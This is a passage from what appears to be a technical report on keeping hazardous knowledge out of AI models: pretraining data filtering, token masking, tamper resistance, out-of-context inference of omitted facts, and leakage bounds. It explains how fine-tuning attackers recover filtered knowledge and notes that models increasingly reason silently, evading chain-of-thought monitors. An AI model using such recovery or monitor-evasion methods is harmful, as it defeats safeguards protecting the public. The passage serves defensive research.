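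Rebuilding a generalized hazardous trace should be harder, because Zhang and colleagues' method starts from the target model's final answers, which are usually correct on mathematics problems and rule out most wrong routes. An attacker who has only "add the water at a suitable stage" in a bread recipe has no such answer to work toward, and a model could produce any number of fluent explanations for the wrong stage. The attacker would have to find the right stage some other way, such as by baking the bread. If a trace blurs the steps but keeps the exact result, reconstruction becomes easier again because the attacker can work backward from a known answer.

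## Removing hazardous text before training: Deep Ignorance and later filtering studies

Generalizing a detail in safety traces achieves little if the model has already been trained on the exact version from the web. Several teams have therefore tried data filtering, the removal of chosen documents or passages before training. Their results are also a benchmark for generalization, which leaves more of the hazardous passage in place than deletion does. If attackers can recover a detail after it has been deleted, generalizing it is unlikely to stop them.

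### Models that never studied the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on data that included text about biology that someone might misuse and some on data without it. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test. Specialists wrote its questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves.

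The filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. The stricter version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the web text and 9% of the more specialized text used in the last stage of training. The milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage and kept those classified as harmless, which reduced the share discarded there to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

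The next table gives the scores. In the first test, the model saw all four answers together, and in the second, it rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, answers together | Hazardous knowledge, answers separate | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Stricter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
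| Milder in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the first test, but did about as well as guessing on the second. Some of the lead they kept may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. The filtered models may also have worked out some answers from the general biology in their training data.

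The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of the documents it flags should be removed. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens of web text can tolerate this loss, but someone with a thousand safety traces can't, which is a good reason to generalize a trace rather than discard it.

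### Further training and supplied information

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models on the kind of papers that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles instead quickly undid one of these later safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model and filtering leaves much less to recover.

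In absolute terms, 10,000 training steps is not many. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. So filtering, like generalizing a detail, protects best when the missing information is hard to find elsewhere.

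Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and a supplied abstract together.

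By the relative test, the damage is limited because anyone who can supply the abstract can also read it, though the model may still help a novice understand or apply it. Based on such results, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sensibly ranks filtering among the most durable defenses available for open models but recommends against relying on it alone.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

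Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had removed harmful documents from the training data. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the model's margin above chance by a third.

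The unfiltered model led by only 8.7 points, so there was little knowledge to remove, and a stronger model would have made a better test. At the chosen setting, filtering did not significantly lower scores for prose, code, general knowledge, mathematics, or harmless chemistry and biology.

Unlike most of the AI studies so far, this one plotted risk against usefulness while varying how harmful a document had to look before the filter removed it. Overly aggressive filtering hurt harmless chemistry and biology most. The equivalent for a safety trace would be losing the harmless steps next to the dangerous one.

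In Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests, the best classifier was a large model that followed written instructions. They then used it as a second check on documents that a smaller, specially trained classifier had flagged. The combination slightly raised the hazardous-knowledge score instead of lowering it, while the smaller classifier worked well alone. They suspect the preliminary tests were misleading because the test documents were artificial. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a rewriting model on invented traces.

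They did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review filtering experiments, which have had mixed results. OpenAI, for example, found filtering ineffective for its open model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when the target is a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that facts and tendencies differ because a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models from Carnegie Mellon, where SafeWeb was developed, did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

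The finding about niche topics counts against generalizing hazardous details, because blurring a few quantities and steps removes far less than filtering out a whole field and leaves the model plenty of related knowledge from which to relearn those details.

### Hiding words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the closest published experiment to removing details from within a document. They wanted models that knew as little as possible about medicine but still knew biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Medical knowledge is harmless and can be tested with existing exams. Biology is closely related, so testing it measures unintended loss of knowledge.

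Their motivation came partly from GPT-2, which learned some French from phrases in the English documents it was trained on. A filter that judges whole documents must either let such phrases through or discard much harmless text with them.

Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not. It used the words on both sides of the token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. They then tested "loss masking", in which the model could read the medical tokens as context but was not trained to predict them, and "removal", in which they also replaced each medical token with a marker meaning "hidden".

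The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. The largest models trained on token-filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable drop in subjects outside biology and medicine.

The best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". Rathi and Radford measured how well the largest filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. It would need about 1/7,000 as much as a model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 as much as one trained with document filtering.

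The figure measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterward. It is also imprecise, because the study's models span only a roughly thousandfold range in compute, so the ratio of 7,000 probably comes from extending the trend below the smallest model.

The advantage in further training was much smaller. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing a leading unlearning method, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. Token removal therefore took about nine times as much text to undo as document filtering.

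Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it barely knows. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models did, with no notable increase in other refusals. Models trained on data filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

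This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove details from safety traces. But the filtered models could not distinguish well between branches of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. Developers usually need finer distinctions, such as a model that refuses the rare dangerous question about baking and answers the many harmless ones.

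### Finding every mention

Medical text is also easier to filter than most hazardous details would be. It contains recognizable terms such as "catheter", and the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text. An instruction like "Hold back a tenth of the water" contains no technical terms, so a classifier would have to identify it as the critical step from context.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Shilov and colleagues found something similar when they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. Missing even a few of the Spanish stories quickly made filtering less effective. A method that confined Spanish to one part of the network, and deleted that part after training, was less affected by unlabeled stories.

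If a rewriter generalizes 95 of 100 mentions of the water trick, five remain in the training data. Those five may be enough for a model to learn the trick, since even GPT-2 could recall made-up facts that appeared once in each pass through its training data.

To compensate for a poor classifier, Rathi and Radford hide anything remotely suspicious and rely on a larger model to learn the harmless material from what is left. This worked in their experiments, but it somewhat reduced general ability. It would suit web text better than a small set of traces, where the hidden harmless material may not appear anywhere else.

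### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hardly changed how well the models predicted other proteins.

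The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved faster. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families, so in this setting, knowledge of one family did little to replace missing data about another.

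But further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and it cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. Most of the relevant protein data are public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of text that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each kind, though, and the evidence on this trend conflicts. The amount of data needed for recovery, as a share of the original training data, grew with size in the protein models but shrank in Rathi and Radford's.

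Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder by adding active suppression to filtering. They again used medicine as the subject to remove, and filtered out the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The next table shows how much medical text each model then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

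| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, recovery took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability. Yet all of these amounts are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about one novel, and two million is perhaps twenty. The attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran defeated every method. Suppression also requires the developer to keep the hazardous text and train on it, which a developer who hoped to discard it may not want to do.

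Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted attack for 300 million. The models and subjects differ, but the way each study measured success probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker succeeds when the filtered model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, and much of that improvement can come from learning how such papers usually read. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. Their test is more relevant to hazardous details, because a model can write fluently about a subject without knowing a specific detail.

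### The dispute over tamper resistance

Slow recovery may be due to how a model's weights are arranged rather than to the missing information. Different sets of weights can give the same answer to every prompt, much as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12, but still learn at different speeds. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether this could explain the results in *Deep Ignorance*. They changed the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models without changing either model's behavior, then trained every version for the same short time on WMDP questions.

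| Model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, equivalent form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one in the original form, but matched it on the training questions in the equivalent form. In the last row, an unfiltered model looks about as resistant as a filtered one, even though it was trained on the hazardous text.

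Rosati and colleagues also proved that the absence of information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. They constructed a simple model that contains no information about the removed data but still learns the task in a single step, because what it already has suits the task perfectly. Similarly, a model that understands dough very well might need to read about the water trick only once.

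At one point, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artifact of how the model was represented. They have weaker evidence for this claim, since the experiment used only three short runs of each version. On new questions, the converted filtered model still scored 6 points below the original unfiltered one, though results varied enough between runs that this could be chance. In their discussion, they make the more modest claim that their result limits what filtering can guarantee, not whether it is useful, which seems right. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

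The objection doesn't change what the filtered model can answer before further training, because the equivalent form gives the same answers. Filtering therefore still protects against an attacker who can only send queries. An attacker with the weights also starts with a model that has little hazardous knowledge, but may be able to restore that knowledge quickly through further training.

### A floor for generalized text

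Suppose a developer has two versions of the same traces, one with the dangerous details generalized (G) and one with those phrases deleted (D). Someone who reads G can cross out the vague phrases and obtain D. With A again standing for what the attacker already knows, the best possible attacker therefore does at least as well with G:

P(success | A and G) ≥ P(success | A and D)

So attackers can do at least as well against the generalized version as against the deleted one. A baker who can guess the oven temperature from a recipe with the number cut out can still guess it when the gap is filled with "hot".

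The rule is less certain for a model trained on the text, because a vague phrase could also confuse the model, as may have happened to the agents in the test by Xu and colleagues. In a *Deep Ignorance* experiment, however, false information often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with either subtle errors or wholesale changes, then added the results to the filtered training data, hoping to make the models harder to teach.

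A model can't learn true facts from correctly falsified papers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess more test answers. Generalized traces would also keep a model familiar with the subject, but with accurate information.

The size of the gap between G and D is unknown. None of these studies replaced a hidden passage with a broader description, although Rathi and Radford's method would make that fairly easy to try. Where they replaced "catheter" with a marker, someone could write "medical device", train an otherwise identical model, and compare how much medical text it takes to retrain each model.

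## Inferring an omitted fact from scattered clues: "Connecting the Dots"

A filter that removed every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data would still leave the fact's consequences, which may appear in many harmless documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first direct test of whether a model can infer a fact that its training data never state. It studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from clues in its training data without seeing those clues in the prompt.

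### An unnamed city

The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short question-and-answer exchanges per city. One exchange gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km, and others gave compass directions. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not simply learn which cities were nearby.

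No single exchange identifies Paris as the hidden city. A distance from Sydney places the hidden city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city gives another circle, and the two usually cross at two points. A third distance rules out one of those points. The researchers added noise to the distances, so in practice it takes more than three to be confident.

After training, GPT-3.5 answered questions with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. When asked which city a label stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It also had to choose a typical food from a list that included foods from neighboring countries, which requires working out the country first. It gave the right food a probability of 57%.

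The attack on the two hospitals worked the same way, except that Alice's employer had to compare the tables himself. Here, the model combined the clues during ordinary training to predict distances, without being asked to identify anything.

### Coins, functions and other hidden facts

The city task was one of five. The next table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the training examples contain | What the model has to infer | Result |
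|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a labeled place | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a labeled coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned the right way between 70% and 80% heads |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a labeled function, such as x + 14 | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions |
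| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, without labels | Which two of five functions they are | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of labeled 0-or-1 values are odd or even | Each value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin result is striking because a single flip reveals almost nothing about a coin's bias. Distinguishing a bias of 70% from one of 80% with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

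GPT-3.5 struggled with functions that multiply a number and then add to it. It could combine two functions it had inferred, but when it had to apply one after the other, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks tested on both models. This suggests the ability grows with scale, though OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned the two models differently. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because those cases would be much more complex.

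They also put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, again without letting it write out its reasoning. The model did worse on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The comparison favors training, because the researchers had chosen tasks that suited it and did not try to improve the prompts. Still, a developer who checks a dataset by showing samples to a model and asking it to guess the omitted fact could wrongly conclude that the dataset is safe.

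A current model that reasons in writing would be a better checker, but not a perfect one. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, on inferring a hidden layout from clues in the prompt and then using it. They mostly did better than open models but did not fully solve the task.

### A familiar city under a false name

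The city experiment may not have involved any missing knowledge. GPT-3.5 already contained a great deal of information about Paris, and training only had to attach the label "City 50337" to it. On this reading, the model linked the clues to existing information rather than discovering a new fact, much as attackers recognized scientists from their redacted interviews.

That seems right for the cities. It is less convincing for the functions, because the researchers also tested addition and subtraction with random numbers up to 1,000, and the model could still state functions such as x + 883. It knew how addition works but had probably seen few examples of that particular function. The same may be true of a hidden quantity in a procedure. A model that understands ovens could plausibly work out the baking temperature for an unfamiliar bread. None of the five tasks required the model to infer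 an entirely unfamiliar mechanism, which would presumably be much harder.

### From a description to the behavior

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied a related kind of inference called abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and infers that it rained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, two of them borrowed from an earlier study, without any examples of how the chatbots talk. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

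In the first experiment, the prompt contained answers in the style of one chatbot, and the researchers asked the model for its name. After one or more German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84% of the time. It did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none. GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without any examples, so the Pangolin result is weaker evidence that it inferred the name from the answers.

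The second experiment is more relevant to generalized traces. The researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had already learned the abstract descriptions took four rounds to use such words half the time, while a model without the descriptions took all seven. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

So a general description may make the specific behavior easier to teach later, at least for a capable model. But the evidence covers only one behavior in one model, and the explanation is uncertain. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl more often during the early rounds but less often later, even as it behaved more like Axolotl.

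In other experiments, models have made inferences that are harder to anticipate. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to act as if it were from the 19th century in general.

### Can a capable model rebuild what a developer removed?

People who discuss data filtering disagree about how much these abilities matter. Some argue that removing dangerous text removes only explicit knowledge, and that a capable model could still work out the answer from general science, especially if the user describes the result they want without naming the procedure. In the bread example, a user who has never heard of the water trick could ask how to get a very wet dough to hold together. Related experiments, engineering principles and even news stories may supply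 pieces of the answer. On this view, the model would be using the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere, so a developer could prevent the reconstruction only by severely weakening its general knowledge or reasoning.

The opposing view is that removing hazardous details still helps, even if a model can infer them. A model that has memorized a procedure can recite it immediately, while one that has to reconstruct it may need a long chain of written reasoning, which takes time and which a monitor can read.

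*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives a reason to expect this. Models often failed to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" when they had to answer immediately, but could if they first wrote down that the performer was John Lennon. If models struggle to combine even two facts silently, they may have to write out the complex reasoning that serious harm requires. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely beat guessing on a simple two-step question about birth years.

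The largest models are now much better at this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success without a written chain of thought. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on many of the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

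This weakens the argument from visibility but doesn't refute it. Rebuilding a long procedure could easily take an expert more than 40 minutes, and a model would probably still have to write down part of that work. But written reasoning is a safeguard only if someone reads it, and attackers can often download the small models that most need to write out their steps and run them in private. Meanwhile, the models that companies can monitor are getting better at reasoning silently.

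### Details to deduce and details to measure

AI models proved several famous conjectures in 2026, so defenders of filtering can no longer say, as they could in 2025, that language models are poor at this kind of innovation in mathematics. Developers should not assume that a model can't find a long chain of deductions just because nobody has published it.

But mathematics is the most favorable case for rebuilding knowledge, because a proof follows from its axioms and a computer can check it without any experiment. Much of a practical procedure can't be derived this way. Anyone who knows that a recipe uses 500 grams of flour and 350 of water can calculate that the water weighs 70% as much as the flour, but they can't work out from first principles that ten minutes is the best time to knead a particular dough before adding the last of the water. A model that understands gluten might suggest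 holding back some of the water and give a sensible range of kneading times, but somebody would have to bake some loaves to find the best one.

A project that trained a model on pre-1900 text illustrates the difference. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning to explain why 19th-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect. Because the prompts supply the observations, even complete success would show that a model can infer a theory from a measurement, but not whether it could have predicted the measurement.

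Generalization should protect measured details better than deducible ones, but the city experiment shows an exception. The location of Paris is a measured detail that can't be deduced from physics, yet GPT-3.5 could infer it because thousands of other facts in the training data depended on it. A measured detail is safest when few other recorded facts depend on it and an attacker can't easily repeat the measurement.

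*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a direct test of whether models can rebuild removed knowledge. Researchers would make a model forget a scientific result and everything that directly supports it, then ask the model to derive the result again from axioms and permitted tools. However, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, found that current unlearning methods often suppress scientific claims only superficially, partly because the claims are so interconnected. A model that passed the test might therefore be remembering the result instead of deriving it.

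### Why a vague phrase can be a clue

In four of the five tasks, the hidden thing had a label that recurred throughout the training data. Treutlein and colleagues suspected that such labels help a model by giving it somewhere to store what it infers and by indicating what there is to infer. GPT-3.5's poor performance on the mixture task, which had no labels, fits this suspicion, although that task was also harder because the model had to identify both functions. The model still beat the baseline, so a label is apparently not essential.

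Generalization can easily create labels of this kind. Suppose a rewriter replaces 230 °C with "the loaf setting" in every trace. In one trace, rolls bake 20 degrees cooler than the loaf setting, and in another, rolls bake at 210 °C. A reader can combine the two to work out the hidden temperature. If the rewriter had deleted the phrase instead, the first trace would only show that rolls bake 20 degrees cooler than something, and a reader couldn't connect that to the loaf.

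A vague phrase also carries information. "Hot" rules out 150 °C, much as a distance from Sydney rules out most of the globe. Downcoding requires an attacker who knows the publisher's exact rule, but training could combine hundreds of such hints without anyone knowing the rule or looking for the omitted fact.

Imran and colleagues' second experiment suggests a further disadvantage of generalizing details. Their comparison model had been given no text about the chatbots, so it roughly corresponds to a model trained on traces with the details deleted. If their result carries over to procedures, a model that has learned to "add the water at a suitable stage" might need fewer examples to learn the exact stage than one trained on traces that omit the step.

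Deletion can also leave clues, because a marker such as "secret step 4" would work as a label if it always stood for the same step. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout pretraining, to keep models from attaching facts to those names. If one placeholder always stood for Paris, it would become another name for Paris, as "City 50337" did.

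The surrounding text can also make up for a missing piece. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, deleting from each an example that at least one question depended on. Three leading models were told to abstain if they lacked the information, but they rarely did, and they often still answered correctly. They may have remembered the puzzles or known something about the languages, but an attacker's model could have the same advantages.

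This complicates the earlier advice to blur a repeated detail the same way every time, because a model can link scattered clues through a consistent, distinctive name. A developer could stay consistent without such a name by always writing an ordinary range that many recipes share, such as 200–260 °C. The comparisons would also need blurring, so that rolls bake "somewhat cooler" than the loaf instead of 20 degrees cooler.

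## A leakage limit for dangerous knowledge: the information censorship proposal

Small clues to a hidden detail can add up, whether they come from vague phrases in training data or from a model's answers. Differential privacy limits how much any one record contributes, but it gives little protection to a fact that many records share. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed limiting how much information leaks about the dangerous conclusion itself. The limit covers the combined leakage from all the answers an attacker receives, whereas the graders in OpenAI's safe-completion training score each answer separately.

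### Counting only forbidden conclusions

Suppose an attacker wants to answer a dangerous question q, and a\* is the answer that the developer wants to hide. The attacker's belief in a\* is p_adv(a\*|q) before consulting the model and p_adv(a\*|h, q) afterward, where h is the record of the exchanges. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage (IIL) as

IIL = p_adv(a\*|h, q) × log [p_adv(a\*|h, q) ÷ p_adv(a\*|q)]

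The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become, and the multiplier gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly sure. Going from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases. With base-2 logarithms, the leakage is about 2.9 bits in the first case and 0.03 bits in the second.

A dangerous question may have several forbidden answers, and A_q stands for the set of them. The expected leakage adds up the terms for all the answers in A_q and averages over the exchanges that might occur:

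I(A_q) = Σ_h p(h) × Σ_(a in A_q) p_adv(a|h, q) × log [p_adv(a|h, q) ÷ p_adv(a|q)]

Ordinary mutual information has the same formula, except that the inner sum covers every possible answer, not only the forbidden ones. It therefore also rises when an attacker becomes sure of a permitted answer, such as a recipe that doesn't make bread. A limit on mutual information could count this as a failure, but Glukhov and colleagues consider it acceptable.

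Their limit requires the expected leakage to stay at or below a chosen value ε for every set of k questions and every attacker in an assumed group. They call a system that meets it an information censorship mechanism. (This ε is an amount of information about forbidden conclusions, so its values are not comparable with those in differential privacy.)

### A hidden number

Suppose a model stores a number from 1 to 16, the attacker thinks all 16 are equally likely, and the only forbidden conclusion is that the number is 8. The attacker asks four questions that each split the 16 numbers in half in a different way, such as whether the number is 8 or less and whether it is even. Each answer rules out half of the remaining numbers.

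| Answers received | Numbers left | Belief in 8, if it is still possible | Leakage in that case | Expected leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.125 bits | 0.0625 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 0.5 bits | 0.125 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 bits | 0.1875 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 4 bits | 0.25 bits |

The expected leakage is much lower because it includes cases where the answers rule out 8. The paper's proofs take this average over everything the attacker considers possible. A developer who knows that the number is 8 should worry about the 4 bits, since this attacker will end up certain of the forbidden conclusion.

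Expected leakage also shrinks as a detail gets harder to guess. If only one of 1,000 equally likely values is forbidden, revealing it has an expected leakage of only about 0.01 bits. A fixed ε can therefore give the weakest protection to the details most worth hiding, unless the assumed group includes attackers who already consider those details fairly likely.

### When the leaks add up to more than their sum

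Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues looked for a way to limit each answer separately and calculate a total. Their composition result is that if each answer leaks at most ε, then

leakage of k answers ≤ kε + dependence between the answers

The dependence term measures how strongly each answer depends on the earlier ones once the truth about q is fixed. It is zero if the truth determines every answer, or if the answers are independent given the truth. The result also assumes that the protection treats each exchange without using the history. The formula fixes the questions in advance, though a real attacker could choose each one after reading the previous answer.

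The four questions about the hidden number fit this result exactly, since each leaks 0.0625 bits alone and all four together leak 0.25. But an attacker could instead ask whether the number is in 1–8 and whether it is in 8–15. Each question again leaks 0.0625 bits alone, and the true number determines both answers, so by this result the pair should leak at most 0.125 bits. The pair actually leaks 0.25 bits, because if both answers are yes, the number must be 8.

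So the composition result is wrong as stated. The last step of its proof works only if every possible conclusion is forbidden, in which case the leakage is ordinary mutual information. A developer could still bound the total leakage by limiting the mutual information in each answer, because leakage about forbidden conclusions never exceeds the information about all conclusions. Each of the two answers carries 1 bit of mutual information, so the total limit is 2 bits, which is valid but very loose. Limiting mutual information would also restrict the harmless conclusions that the new measure was designed to leave alone.

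The result was inspired by work on Pufferfish privacy, including *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022). Pufferfish is a relative of differential privacy in which the publisher specifies which secrets to protect and what attackers may believe. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that such limits can fail badly when combined. In a version of the paper's example that uses the 16 numbers, the secret is whether the true number is odd or even. A program publishes the true number next to a random decoy of the other kind, always with the odd one first. If it publishes "3, 8", the attacker still has no idea which is real. If it runs again and publishes "11, 8", the true number must be 8.

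Each run by itself leaks nothing about the secret, so kε is zero and the dependence term accounts for the whole leak. Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish limits add up reliably only under conditions like those of differential privacy. For a hidden number, such a condition would make the model give each answer with nearly the same probability whatever the number was, so honest users who needed the number couldn't learn it either.

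### What honest users lose

Glukhov and colleagues also derived a limit on usefulness, which they measure as the information an honest user gains from an answer. For any dangerous question on the developer's list,

user's information ≤ ε + N + P

N is how uncertain the user would still be about their own question if they knew the answer to the dangerous one. P is the information the model's answer gives about permitted answers to the dangerous question. The inequality holds because whatever the user learns is either about the dangerous question or goes beyond it. The first part is at most ε for forbidden conclusions plus P for permitted ones, and the second is at most N.

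Suppose a user wants the hidden number for a harmless reason. N is zero because the user and the attacker have the same question. If all 16 numbers are forbidden, P is also zero, so the user can learn at most ε of the 4 bits needed to identify the number. If only the number 8 is forbidden, P can be as high as 3.75 bits, and the limit barely restricts the user. It also barely restricts someone who asks about the weather, because N is then large.

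So the trade-off seems severe only where honest and malicious users need the same information, which is a narrower claim than the paper's statement that such defenses "inevitably incur a safety-utility trade-off". Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, proved a related trade-off for internal representations in machine-learning systems, between their usefulness for a task and the information they leak beyond it.

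One system that Glukhov and colleagues propose can make a model much less useful. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is ε divided by the worst expected leakage of any single question. Asking whether the number is 8 leaks 0.25 bits on average. To keep ten such questions to a total of 0.025 bits, the developer could set ε at 0.0025 for each, which makes t 1%. If blanks are worthless to honest users, the model loses 99% of its usefulness wherever the system applies. An attacker who asks ten times still has almost a 10% chance of getting a real answer.

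### Which conclusions, and which attackers?

To apply the limit, a developer needs a list of dangerous questions and their forbidden answers. Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage on 99 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP test, where the list is easy to write because only the correct option is forbidden. A procedure has no fixed set of options, so A_q would have to include every substitute that works, such as the 210-degree loaf. Otherwise, a model could reveal a missing substitute with no measured leakage. The developer may not know every substitute.

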